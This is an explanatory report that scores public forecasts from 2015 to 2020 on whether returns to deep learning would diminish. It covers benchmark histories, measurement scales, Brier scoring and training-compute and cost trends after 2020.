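# Scoring the forecasts of 2015 to 2020 about whether returns to deep learning would diminish

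## Deep learning from 2012 to 2020 and the argument over its future

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples, using a network of simple calculating units arranged in many layers. Modern image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use it. The idea is decades old, but it became practical only around 2012, when researchers had enough data and fast enough chips. Over the next eight years the networks grew enormously, and so did the cost of building them. Between 2015 and 2020 researchers, executives and commentators argued in public over whether deep learning would keep improving with more computing power, data and money, or would soon level off.

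### Networks, training and the units of the argument

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, illustrates neural networks with a standard example, reading handwritten digits. The network has a row of input units, one for each pixel, then one or more hidden layers, then ten output units, one for each digit. Every connection between units has a number called its weight. A hidden unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the answer on. "Deep" means only that there are many hidden layers. The weights make up nearly all of what researchers call the network's parameters.

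Training sets the weights. They start random, so the first answers are useless. For each labelled example, the computer calculates the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicted the right answer. Suppose the picture shows a 7 and the network gives "7" a probability of 25%. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 1.39. At 50% it would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero. A procedure called back-propagation works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the computer then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of adjustments, the network can also classify new pictures, provided they resemble those in the training set. Language models learn the same way, with the next word of a text as the right answer.

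A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 0.3 × 1.7, and training compute is the total number of these operations used in training. If the digit reader has 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, its first layer needs 78,400 multiplications and about as many additions for each picture, or roughly 157,000 FLOP. Calculating the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the answer, which triples the total for each picture. With 60,000 pictures and ten passes through them, training this small network takes about 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP.

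OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models, applied the same method to well-known systems in its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*. AlexNet, the image network that opened the period, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. AlexNet took less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days.

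A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. In the early years the most closely watched one was ImageNet, a contest in recognising photographs. Competitors trained their programs on more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories and tested them on new ones. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.

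### From AlexNet to GPT-3

Before 2012, most progress in image recognition came from hand-designed features, which were formulas that pick out edges, corners or textures. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a network with eight layers and 60 million parameters that learned its features from raw pixels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a later summary of their paper under the same title, reports a top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 ImageNet test, against 25.7% for the best earlier method. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games. The researchers found that removing any one of the main layers made the results worse, and they expected faster chips and bigger datasets to improve the results without any new ideas.

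Other groups added layers, and in the 2014 contest a 19-layer network brought the error down to 7.5%. But past a certain depth, adding layers made results worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the first guess of the 34-layer network was wrong on 28.54% of pictures, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer one. The deeper network did worse even on the pictures it had trained on. In principle, a 34-layer network can match an 18-layer one by copying it and letting the additional layers pass their input along unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

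The remedy was a shortcut connection, which carries the input x of a block of layers around the block and adds it back at the end. The block then outputs F(x) + x, so its layers have to learn only the correction F(x). Where no correction helps, training can push F towards zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, and a combination of networks up to 152 layers deep won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. Greater depth had improved accuracy, but only after a change of design. The 152-layer network also used less arithmetic than the best-known 19-layer design, with 11.3 billion multiply-and-add steps per picture compared with 19.6 billion.

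In 2016 attention turned to Go, a board game with about 250 legal moves per turn, too many for a computer to search exhaustively. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a closed match in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1, according to a University of Alberta timeline. One of its networks proposed moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, noted that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. The program played better with more hardware. A version running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs won 77% of its games against a version on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. These figures describe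 the hardware used during play, not training.

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It played on 4 of Google's AI chips, while the older version had used 48. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) gave most of the credit to the change of algorithm. But OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, so it could be cited both by people who thought progress came from better ideas and by people who thought it came from more compute.

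*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network design for language. Earlier translation networks mostly processed a sentence word by word, and each step had to wait for the one before, which left much of a parallel chip idle. The Transformer instead used attention, a calculation that relates every word to every other word at once. The larger model in the paper trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs. On English-to-German translation it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, more than 2 points above the previous best. On English-to-French translation it beat a combination of networks that had taken about 50 times as much training compute. At the time this was a result about efficiency, but the parallel design also made much larger training runs practical.

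OpenAI tried larger runs. GPT-2, from February 2019, was a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes it as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times as many parameters and more than ten times as much data. It set records on several language benchmarks without training on any of them. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, it got 63% right, compared with the previous record of 59% and human scores above 95%. It could answer questions and summarise, but far less well than specialised systems, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI expected more compute and data to improve its results further.

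GPT-3 followed in 2020 with much the same design and 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) puts its training compute at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, about 600,000 times AlexNet's. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, an ability mostly absent in GPT-2 (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021). *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers at a workshop found it remarkable that this ability came merely from a larger model and more data. Also in 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to compute, data and model size. Forecasters in 2020 therefore had evidence that nobody had in 2017.

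### Why informed people disagreed

The argument was hard to settle partly because nobody could cleanly separate the causes of the gains. OpenAI's 2018 analysis lists three inputs to AI progress (algorithms, data and compute) but tracks only compute because the other two are hard to measure. From AlexNet to the Transformer, these inputs kept changing together. The 2015 image networks were deeper, but they also had shortcut connections. AlphaGo used a great deal of hardware and a new way to combine networks with search. GPT-2 and GPT-3 came closer to a clean test of scale, since they changed little apart from size and data, but they arrived late in the period.

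Deep learning had its first big successes in vision and speech. In December 2017 François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote a popular deep-learning library, remarked that most problems in these fields had entered "diminishing returns territory" in 2016–2017; Marcus put the remark at the head of his paper. The ImageNet figures made this a reasonable view. Once the error is 3.57%, no method can gain more than 3.57 points, so the leap of 2012 cannot happen again. But the same figures could also fit a technique that was still improving quickly. The error fell by more than half between 2014 and 2015, and because it cannot fall below zero, it has to flatten eventually, however fast the technique improves.

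At first, deep learning had fewer successes with language. Marcus cites an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on sixteen networks that answered questions about a short text. When Jia and Liang added an irrelevant but similar-sounding sentence to the text, average accuracy dropped from 75% to 36%. To a sceptic, this meant that the networks were matching surface patterns and that more training of the same kind would not produce understanding. An optimist could answer that the networks were small and had seen little text. Neither side had a decisive experiment before GPT-3.

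Even some supporters of scaling had doubts. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen admits to having suspected, based on the large language models released shortly before GPT-3, that returns to scale had started to diminish and that by 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify.

Funding was a separate worry. Training compute for the most demanding systems was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than chips were getting cheaper, so the largest training runs kept getting more expensive. AI had also lost its backers before, in periods called AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed, usually after the technology failed to deliver what had been promised. Histories of the field generally list two. The first came in the 1970s, when the British and American governments cut their support. The second began in the late 1980s, when the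 market collapsed for expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules. This history was a reason to ask whether investors would stay patient if progress slowed even a little. Here too the evidence was mixed, because when OpenAI extended its compute estimates back to 1959, it found that the earlier winters and booms had had little effect on the compute researchers used to train models.

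The public forecasts of these years fall into four groups. Some forecasters expected training to become too expensive for the growth in compute to continue. Others took flattening benchmark scores as a sign that deep learning was nearing its limits. Critics such as Marcus argued that it lacked something essential, for instance a way to handle abstract rules, which more data and compute would not supply. The fourth group expected more scale to keep working, with existing methods or modest improvements on them.

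For researchers in AI safety, who try to prevent harm from powerful AI systems, which of these was right affected both how long they had to prepare and what they should study. If scale kept working, powerful systems could arrive about as fast as companies could buy chips, leaving little time. If an essential piece was missing, the date depended on a discovery that nobody could predict. Someone who expected powerful AI to grow out of large trained networks had good reason to study how such networks fail, but that work might not carry over to a different kind of system. OpenAI argued in 2018 that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it critical to begin work on safety and malicious use at once, before the question was settled.

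## Turning a remark about diminishing returns into a claim that can be scored

Many remarks made between 2015 and 2020 about the future of deep learning were too vague, as stated, to mark right or wrong. Chollet's phrase "diminishing returns territory" could mean that each added chip improved accuracy less, that vision and speech had few errors left to remove, or that deep learning as a whole was running out of room to improve. Any of these can be true while the others are false. To score such a remark, a scorer has to decide which returns the speaker meant, separate the observation from the inference, and fix a date, a measure and a scale of verdicts. Forecasts stated as probabilities need their own scoring formula. The remarks must also be chosen fairly, because a lopsided selection can make either side look right.

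### Loss per unit of compute

In the narrowest sense, returns are the drop in loss that an added unit of training compute buys. The usual scaling law is a power law:

L = L0 + a·C^(−b)

In the formula L = L0 + aC^(−b), L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are positive numbers that researchers fit to their measurements. L0 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) works through OpenAI's 2020 result for language models, in which b was about 0.05 and L0 was zero. With those values, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.891, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Returns are worse if L0 is positive. For example, if the loss is 3 and half of that is L0, ten times the compute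 reduces only the other 1.5, to 1.34, so the total falls by about 5%.

Returns in this sense diminish by definition. The slope of the curve is −ab·C^(−b−1), which gets closer to zero as C grows, so each added FLOP lowers the loss by less than the one before. Someone who forecast only this was restating the formula, so no later event could have proved them wrong. A testable forecast has to include something more, such as a prediction that the loss of larger models will lie above the curve that fits the smaller ones.

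Even the 11% is hard to interpret. Loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so when it falls from 6 to 3, the typical probability the model gives to the right word rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. Whether that twentyfold gain is worthwhile for a millionfold increase in compute depends on how the model will be used.

Returns per FLOP also differ from progress per year. As long as compute grows tenfold a year, the loss in this example falls by 11% a year. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) point out in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that exponential growth in an input can offset falling returns to each unit of it. They found that in American weather forecasting, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a drop of only a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts. But the weather agency's computing power grew nearly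 a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, and the average error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Forecasts improved over those 45 years even though the returns to computing power were poor.

### Scores on a benchmark

Most commentators judged progress by benchmark scores, and whether those scores show diminishing returns can depend on how they are expressed. Sarah Constantin changed her mind for this reason after publishing her January 2017 review of AI performance trends, which plotted results for games, images, speech, translation and other language tasks. She had written that in image recognition, both the returns to scale and the improvements over time seemed to be flattening out. She later added a correction at the top, which explains that gains in the raw score had to shrink near the maximum, but that the negative logarithm of the error rate had risen in a roughly straight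 line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012. The text under the correction still describes a "leveling-off".

The ImageNet figures make the difference easy to see.

| Improvement | Top-5 error before | Top-5 error after | Fall in percentage points | Rise in −ln(error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet over the best earlier method | 25.7% | 17.0% | 8.7 | 0.41 |
| 2015 winner over the 19-layer network of 2014 | 7.5% | 3.57% | 3.9 | 0.74 |

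In percentage points, the later gain is less than half the earlier one. On the logarithmic scale it is almost twice as large, because AlexNet removed about a third of the remaining errors and the 2015 network removed more than half. (The comparison is rough, since AlexNet's figures come from the 2010 test.)

Progress sometimes slows even on a logarithmic scale. Constantin also looked at MNIST, the standard test of reading handwritten digits. The best error rate was 0.7–0.8% in 1998, about 0.4% five years later, and 0.21% within twenty years. The first halving took five years and the second took ten to fifteen (the review gives twenty, which does not fit its own figures), so progress slowed on both a linear and a logarithmic scale. The slowdown hardly mattered by then, since an error rate of 0.21% is 21 mistakes in a test set of 10,000 pictures.

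The same problem arises with games. Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, and a lead of D points means odds of 10^(D/400) to 1 in the stronger player's favour. A lead of 100 points gives odds of 1.78 to 1, or an expected score of 64%. Constantin noted that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware had produced only roughly linear growth in Elo, or even less. But linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning, so the review gave a favourable summary for games, "you get out what you put in".

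That summary is too generous. Thompson and colleagues compared Go programs since 1990 and found that programs with ten times the computing power were rated 246 Elo points higher on average. If that trend held exactly, the results would be as follows.

| Increase in computing power | Gain in Elo | Odds of beating the original program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 246 | 4 to 1 |
| 100 times | 492 | 17 to 1 |
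| 1,000 times | 738 | 70 to 1 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds of winning by only four. The real return to hardware may be lower, because newer programs also had better algorithms, and computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation in strength. DeepMind's comparison of two versions of AlphaGo comes closer to isolating the effect of hardware. The larger version had more than twenty times as many chips and won 77% of its games against the smaller one, which is odds of only 3.3 to 1.

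Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on whether it is measured in Elo or in odds. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) points out that any measure that grows in a straight line can be made exponential, and the reverse. Its author, the computer scientist Ed Felten, preferred Elo because chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of players evenly along it, 200 points apart. One reader objected that we only have a ranking of players from weak to strong, so any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten granted that this might hold for chess but thought error rates in image recognition were a natural measure. Constantin's correction suggests that the choice remains open even there. Raw accuracy suits a user who wants to know how many more pictures will get the right label, while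 the logarithm of the error rate suits a researcher who wants to know whether the method is still removing a steady share of its mistakes. In this audit, each forecast is judged on the measure the forecaster used, with a note where another reasonable scale would reverse the verdict.

### Usefulness per dollar and progress towards general intelligence

Customers and investors care about what a system can do for its price, and usefulness can grow quickly while benchmark scores crawl. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple model of how. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a language model gets each step right with probability p. The chance of finishing t steps is p^t. The longest task the model can finish with probability s therefore has

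H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With s at 50%, an accuracy of 90% per step allows tasks of about 7 steps, 99% allows 69, and 99.9% allows 693. A benchmark of single steps would record the last improvement as 0.9 of a percentage point, although the model can now handle tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the system never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with an easy task. They gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a wrong total in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken about 69 turns. The gap arose partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their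 earlier ones, though models that reasoned before answering did not. Larger models still lasted much longer than small ones. The formula therefore exaggerates how far a given model will get, but small gains in accuracy did let models complete longer tasks.

Even the length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't measure financial returns. Forethought argues that these returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality, perhaps fast enough that each larger investment earns a higher return than the last, but the essay gives no revenue figures to support this. A forecast about usefulness can't be scored from a loss curve alone. It needs evidence about revenue, adoption or completed work, and about the price of compute.

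Progress towards general intelligence is the hardest sense to score. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, write that a forecast's target should be well specified and open to unambiguous evaluation, and that nobody had a metric for progress towards general machine intelligence. They contrast this with chess. In their 1995 AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Surveys get around the lack of a metric by defining the target, for example as machines that outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Such a definition lets people recognise when the target has been reached, but not measure how close they are to it.

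The last step is to look for concrete tests. The claim that a network trained only on text will not be able to do some task can be scored if the critic named the task, whereas "Deep learning will not lead to general intelligence" cannot be scored yet. If a system later passes the test, the critic may reply, perhaps correctly, that it did so without the understanding the test was supposed to reveal. The forecast is still scored against the test as the critic stated it at the time.

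### Premise and conclusion

The most common mistake about returns was to observe them in one sense and draw a conclusion about them in another. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 noticed that ImageNet scores were flattening and inferred that deep learning would soon stop producing more capable systems. The observation could be accurate, but the inference also depends on image recognition being representative of everything else the method might do. A single verdict on the forecast would hide that difference, so each forecast splits into a premise, about inputs, trends or missing abilities, and a conclusion about future progress.

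The forecast in Felten's post can be split into a premise and a conclusion. The premise is that chess has a ceiling and that programs were close to it. Suppose a player makes a mistake on 1% of moves and a game lasts fifty moves. The player then errs about once every two games and plays the other games perfectly. Against an opponent who never errs, that earns at least a quarter of the points, so the player is no more than about 200 Elo points below perfection. Felten used research on the error rates of real programs to estimate the ceiling at around 3600. The leading program, Stockfish, stood near 3400, and DeepMind's AlphaZero perhaps near 3500. Ratings had historically grown by about 50 points a year, so the conclusion is that they would probably go flat within a few years.

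Felten's forecast is better than most from the period because it gives a mechanism, a number and a rough date, but scoring it still takes some decisions. Thompson and colleagues give Stockfish's rating in July 2021 as 3547, which is below the supposed ceiling. It implies a gain of about 42 points a year since Felten wrote, which is hardly flat. But rating lists differ in their opponents and hardware, so figures from two lists may not be comparable. Felten also did not say how small a yearly gain would count as flat.

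Some well-known remarks contain only half of a scorable claim, and a scorer who supplies the missing half is scoring a forecast that nobody made. Chollet's remark, for example, was about 2016 and 2017 and drew no conclusion about later years.

### Dates, measures and verdicts

Each premise and each conclusion gets one of four verdicts. "Right" means that what the forecaster described was true or happened by the date, and "wrong" means that it wasn't true or didn't happen by then. "Partly right" applies when only some parts of a claim held, when a claim holds on one reasonable measure but fails on another, or when an event came slightly late. "Too vague to score" applies when the wording is so loose that two careful people could agree on every fact and still disagree on the verdict.

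If the forecaster gave a date, that date applies. "Soon" and "in a few years" count as five years. The deadline for a claim with no date is December 2026, six to twelve years after it was made. Even with this deadline, "deep learning will eventually hit a wall" and "scale will eventually be enough" are too vague to score unless the surrounding text narrows the time, because neither can be proved false by any particular date.

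Deadlines can also make a nearly correct forecast score badly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes an event that was due by 7 July and happened on 14 July. A forecaster who had thought it likely a year in advance gets a bad score for being a week out. The paper's survey avoided this by turning each researcher's answers into a curve with a probability for every date. Ordinary remarks have no such curve, so a remark counts as partly right if the event was late by no more than a quarter of the time between the remark and its deadline. The quarter is arbitrary, but it applies to optimists and sceptics alike.

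A forecast needs to define its measure as carefully as its date. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage tried hard to be specific in the forecasts he published for 2017, but when he marked them publicly in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), he still found plenty of room for interpretation. He had forecast that deep learning would bring progress in the video game StarCraft, and that one of the top three programs in an annual tournament would use it. The fourth-place program used deep learning. Brundage could not tell from his original wording whether the tournament result was essential to the forecast, so he marked it false to avoid favouring himself.

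His forecasts for Atari video games raised a problem that matters more here, which is whether a result should count if it used far more compute than earlier systems. Scores were medians over several dozen games, on a scale where random play gets 0% and a professional game tester gets 100%. Brundage gave an 80% chance that the best score by the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500%, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%. Both forecasts came true when a system called Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more compute than its predecessors. The best result Brundage knew of on comparable resources was 223%, and Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher he consulted, thought the forecasts would not have come true at equal compute. Results like Ape-X's count for a forecast about what happens when people add compute, but not for one about better methods with a fixed amount of compute.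 If the forecaster did not specify, the result counts and the extra compute is noted in the verdict.

Some forecasts are hedged. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it "may be a hundred years" before a computer beat humans at Go. Strictly speaking, "may be" rules nothing out, but few readers would have expected AlphaGo to do it nineteen years later, in 2016. Readers attach very different numbers to the same words, so a scorer who translated "may well be" into, say, 60% would be marking a probability of their own invention. A better test is whether a prediction, a warning or a piece of advice depended on the claim. If one did, the scorer treats the claim as "more likely than not" and labels the verdict "hedged". If the speaker only mentioned a possibility and moved on, the claim is too vague to score. Hut's remark was itself the prediction, so the scorer would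 mark it wrong and label the verdict "hedged".

By these rules, Constantin's premise that progress in image recognition was flattening is partly right, because it holds for raw accuracy but not for the logarithm of the error. She deserves separate credit for correcting it. Her conclusion that "we may be getting close to the limits of deep-learning performance" in image recognition, perhaps at about human level, is too vague to score because it doesn't specify an error rate that would count as beyond the limit. The hedging alone would not exempt it from scoring, since the review relied on this conclusion when it suggested that far-superhuman ability was more likely in games.

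### Forecasts with probabilities

A forecast such as "80% likely by the end of 2017" cannot be simply right or wrong, because someone who says 80% expects to miss one time in five. The usual tool is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

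In a third forecast, from the same list as the two Atari forecasts, Brundage gave a 70% chance to clearly superhuman play on the difficult game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and that forecast failed.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari median between 300% and 500% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Atari median between 400% and 500% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Superhuman *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |

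The gaps add up to 0.69, for an average of 0.23 across the three forecasts, slightly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. If only results at equal compute count, the first two forecasts fail as well. Their gaps become 0.64 and 0.36, and the score rises to 0.50, twice as bad as saying 50%. The forecaster's skill is the same in both cases, so the difference in score comes only from how the question is read.

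If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p equals q, so nobody gains on average by exaggerating. The second term is the unpredictability of the event itself, which no skill can remove. Brier scores on different questions are therefore hard to compare, because someone who forecasts only near-certainties will beat someone who forecasts coin flips. Brundage's list included one near-certainty, a 95% forecast that human-level AI would not arrive in 2017. He reported an overall score of 0.22, but his sum included a conditional forecast that he had said he would leave out. Without that forecast the score is 0.21, and without the near-certainty as well it is 0.23.

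Few of the public remarks from 2015 to 2020 came with probabilities. This report gives Brier scores to those few and only verdicts to the rest.

### Choosing which forecasts to score

By 2018, the research project AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, according to Zhang and colleagues. No similar collection seems to exist for remarks about returns to deep learning, so any selection starts from the famous or badly mistaken remarks that people still quote.

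Computer Go shows how much this can distort the record. In a post of February 2016, Brundage wrote that he knew of no rigorous survey behind the claim that experts had thought AlphaGo's first victory was a decade away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had given that estimate in *Wired*. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Brundage also recalls asking the games researcher Michael Bowling in 2015 and hearing five years at most. Accounts of AlphaGo repeated the pessimistic estimate but mostly left out the better forecasts. Bowling's answer is less reliable evidence, however, because Brundage reported the conversation after the outcome was known.

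Success also changes what people remember having believed. According to Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, researchers largely shrugged at GPT-3 when it appeared, and half a year later were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along". Gwern had championed scaling and is hardly a neutral witness. Whether or not this account is accurate, a claim of foresight counts only if its author can point to a text from before the event.

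An opponent's paraphrase of a forecast cannot replace the original wording. On Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had said on Facebook that progress in Go confirmed his predictions from an earlier debate between them. The two men disagreed about what that debate had been about, so only the debate itself, not Hanson's summary, can settle what Yudkowsky predicted.

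Online texts also change after publication. Constantin marked her correction clearly. Gwern's 2022 essay now has later comments in square brackets among the original predictions, and someone who copies a passage carelessly can mistake a comment from 2025 for a prediction from 2022. Small unmarked changes are harder to spot. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI's 2018 analysis as finding that compute doubled every 3.5 months, while people now usually cite 3.4. Either figure implies roughly elevenfold growth per year, so the difference doesn't matter here, but a similar discrepancy in a forecast's date could change a verdict.

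When one writer repeats another's argument, counting both as independent would give that argument double weight. For example, Constantin's review reprints Brundage's graph of AlphaGo's hardware and quotes his view that the field had found general ways to build narrow systems, but not yet ways to build general ones. Marcus's use of Chollet's remark is similar. Outcomes can overlap too, as when Ape-X alone decided two of Brundage's Atari forecasts.

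Written rules let other people see these biases, though they don't remove them. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists its conditions for including a game between a human and a program: a leading program, a full-size board, a known rating for the human, a known handicap of fewer than 18 stones, and enough publicity for the site's author to have heard of the game. The last condition is a source of bias that most collections leave unstated. Zhang and colleagues also account for every response they excluded. Of 524 responses, they excluded 214 that skipped the forecasting questions, 12 with probabilities that failed to rise over time, and 2 with unintelligible text, which left 296.

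The audit of the 2015–2020 forecasts follows these rules:

- The forecaster made the claim in public between January 2015 and December 2020. Claims from 2020, the year of the scaling laws, carry a mark.
- The claim concerns what more compute, data or money would do for deep learning, or whether that growth could continue.
- The original wording survives with a date, either in the source itself or in a verbatim quotation from the time. Paraphrases and later recollections can provide background but get no verdict.
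- Where an author edited a text, the earliest wording that one can date gets the verdict, and any correction appears beside it.
- People who repeat the same argument count once when it comes to comparing kinds of reasoning.
- A forecast does not need to be famous, and sceptics and optimists have to meet the same conditions.

The result is still a selection of forecasts that someone thought worth preserving. It is useful for comparing kinds of reasoning, such as whether people who extended a measured trend did better than people who argued from an ability that systems lacked. Because it omits researchers who said nothing in public or whom nobody quoted, it is not a basis for estimating what percentage of researchers were right.

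## What happened to compute, cost and capability after 2020

Between 2020 and 2025 the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold. In 2020 GPT-3 could not solve simple programming exercises; in November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. Progress was uneven, though. In late 2024 larger runs of pre-training began to disappoint the companies that paid for them. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Much of the later improvement came from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and from letting models reason at length before answering.

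### Training runs and their cost

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. As of September 2026, the largest training run it knew of was still that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

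Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, but the number of chips and the length of the run give a rough estimate. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. That is about 57 million chip-hours, or $57–114 million at an assumed price of $1 to $2 per chip-hour. Nvidia's next chip, the H100, does about three times as much work per hour. The table applies the same calculation to other models, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and assuming A100s for the 2023 models and H100s for the later ones. The figure for GPT-3 is the usual estimate from outside OpenAI.

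| Year | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 | $4–5 million |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 | $60–110 million |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 | $140–270 million |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 120 | $35–70 million |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 | $450–900 million |

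These costs cover only chip time for the final run, not staff or failed experiments, and Google trains on its own chips, so the figures could easily be off by a factor of two. Compute also grew less steadily than "fivefold a year" suggests. No 2024 model with an Epoch estimate used more compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023. Grok 3 then raised the record ninefold in early 2025, and the record has barely moved since. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, it grew about 4.2-fold a year on average, at the lower end of Epoch's range. If nobody trained a larger model before September 2026, the average since GPT-3 drops to about 3.2-fold, but a company could have trained one without disclosing it.

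Companies achieved this growth by training for longer as well as by buying more chips. Longer training accounts for about a third of the scaling since 2018, according to Epoch AI. That source of growth will run out, because a run that lasts too long finishes with outdated chips and methods.

The final training run is only a small part of what AI companies spend. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. This money pays for experiments and answering customers' questions as well as training.

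The companies that build the data centres spend far more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the big cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in June 2026 that investment by five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on course to overtake the money from their operations by the third quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks had reached 1.4% of American GDP by the first quarter, up from 0.7% before the boom.

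OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue also grew, from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026 (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Investors did stay patient through 2026, and this growth gave them some reason to. It is still unclear whether the investment will earn a profit, since most of the data centres are new and $105 billion is only about a seventh of what the cloud companies spend each year. That comparison is loose because the data centres also serve many other customers.

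### Efficiency and prices

Epoch's researchers estimate that, each year, better methods cut the compute needed to reach the same pre-training result to about a third. Training compute also grew fivefold a year, so a year's progress was equivalent to using about 15 times as much compute with the old methods.

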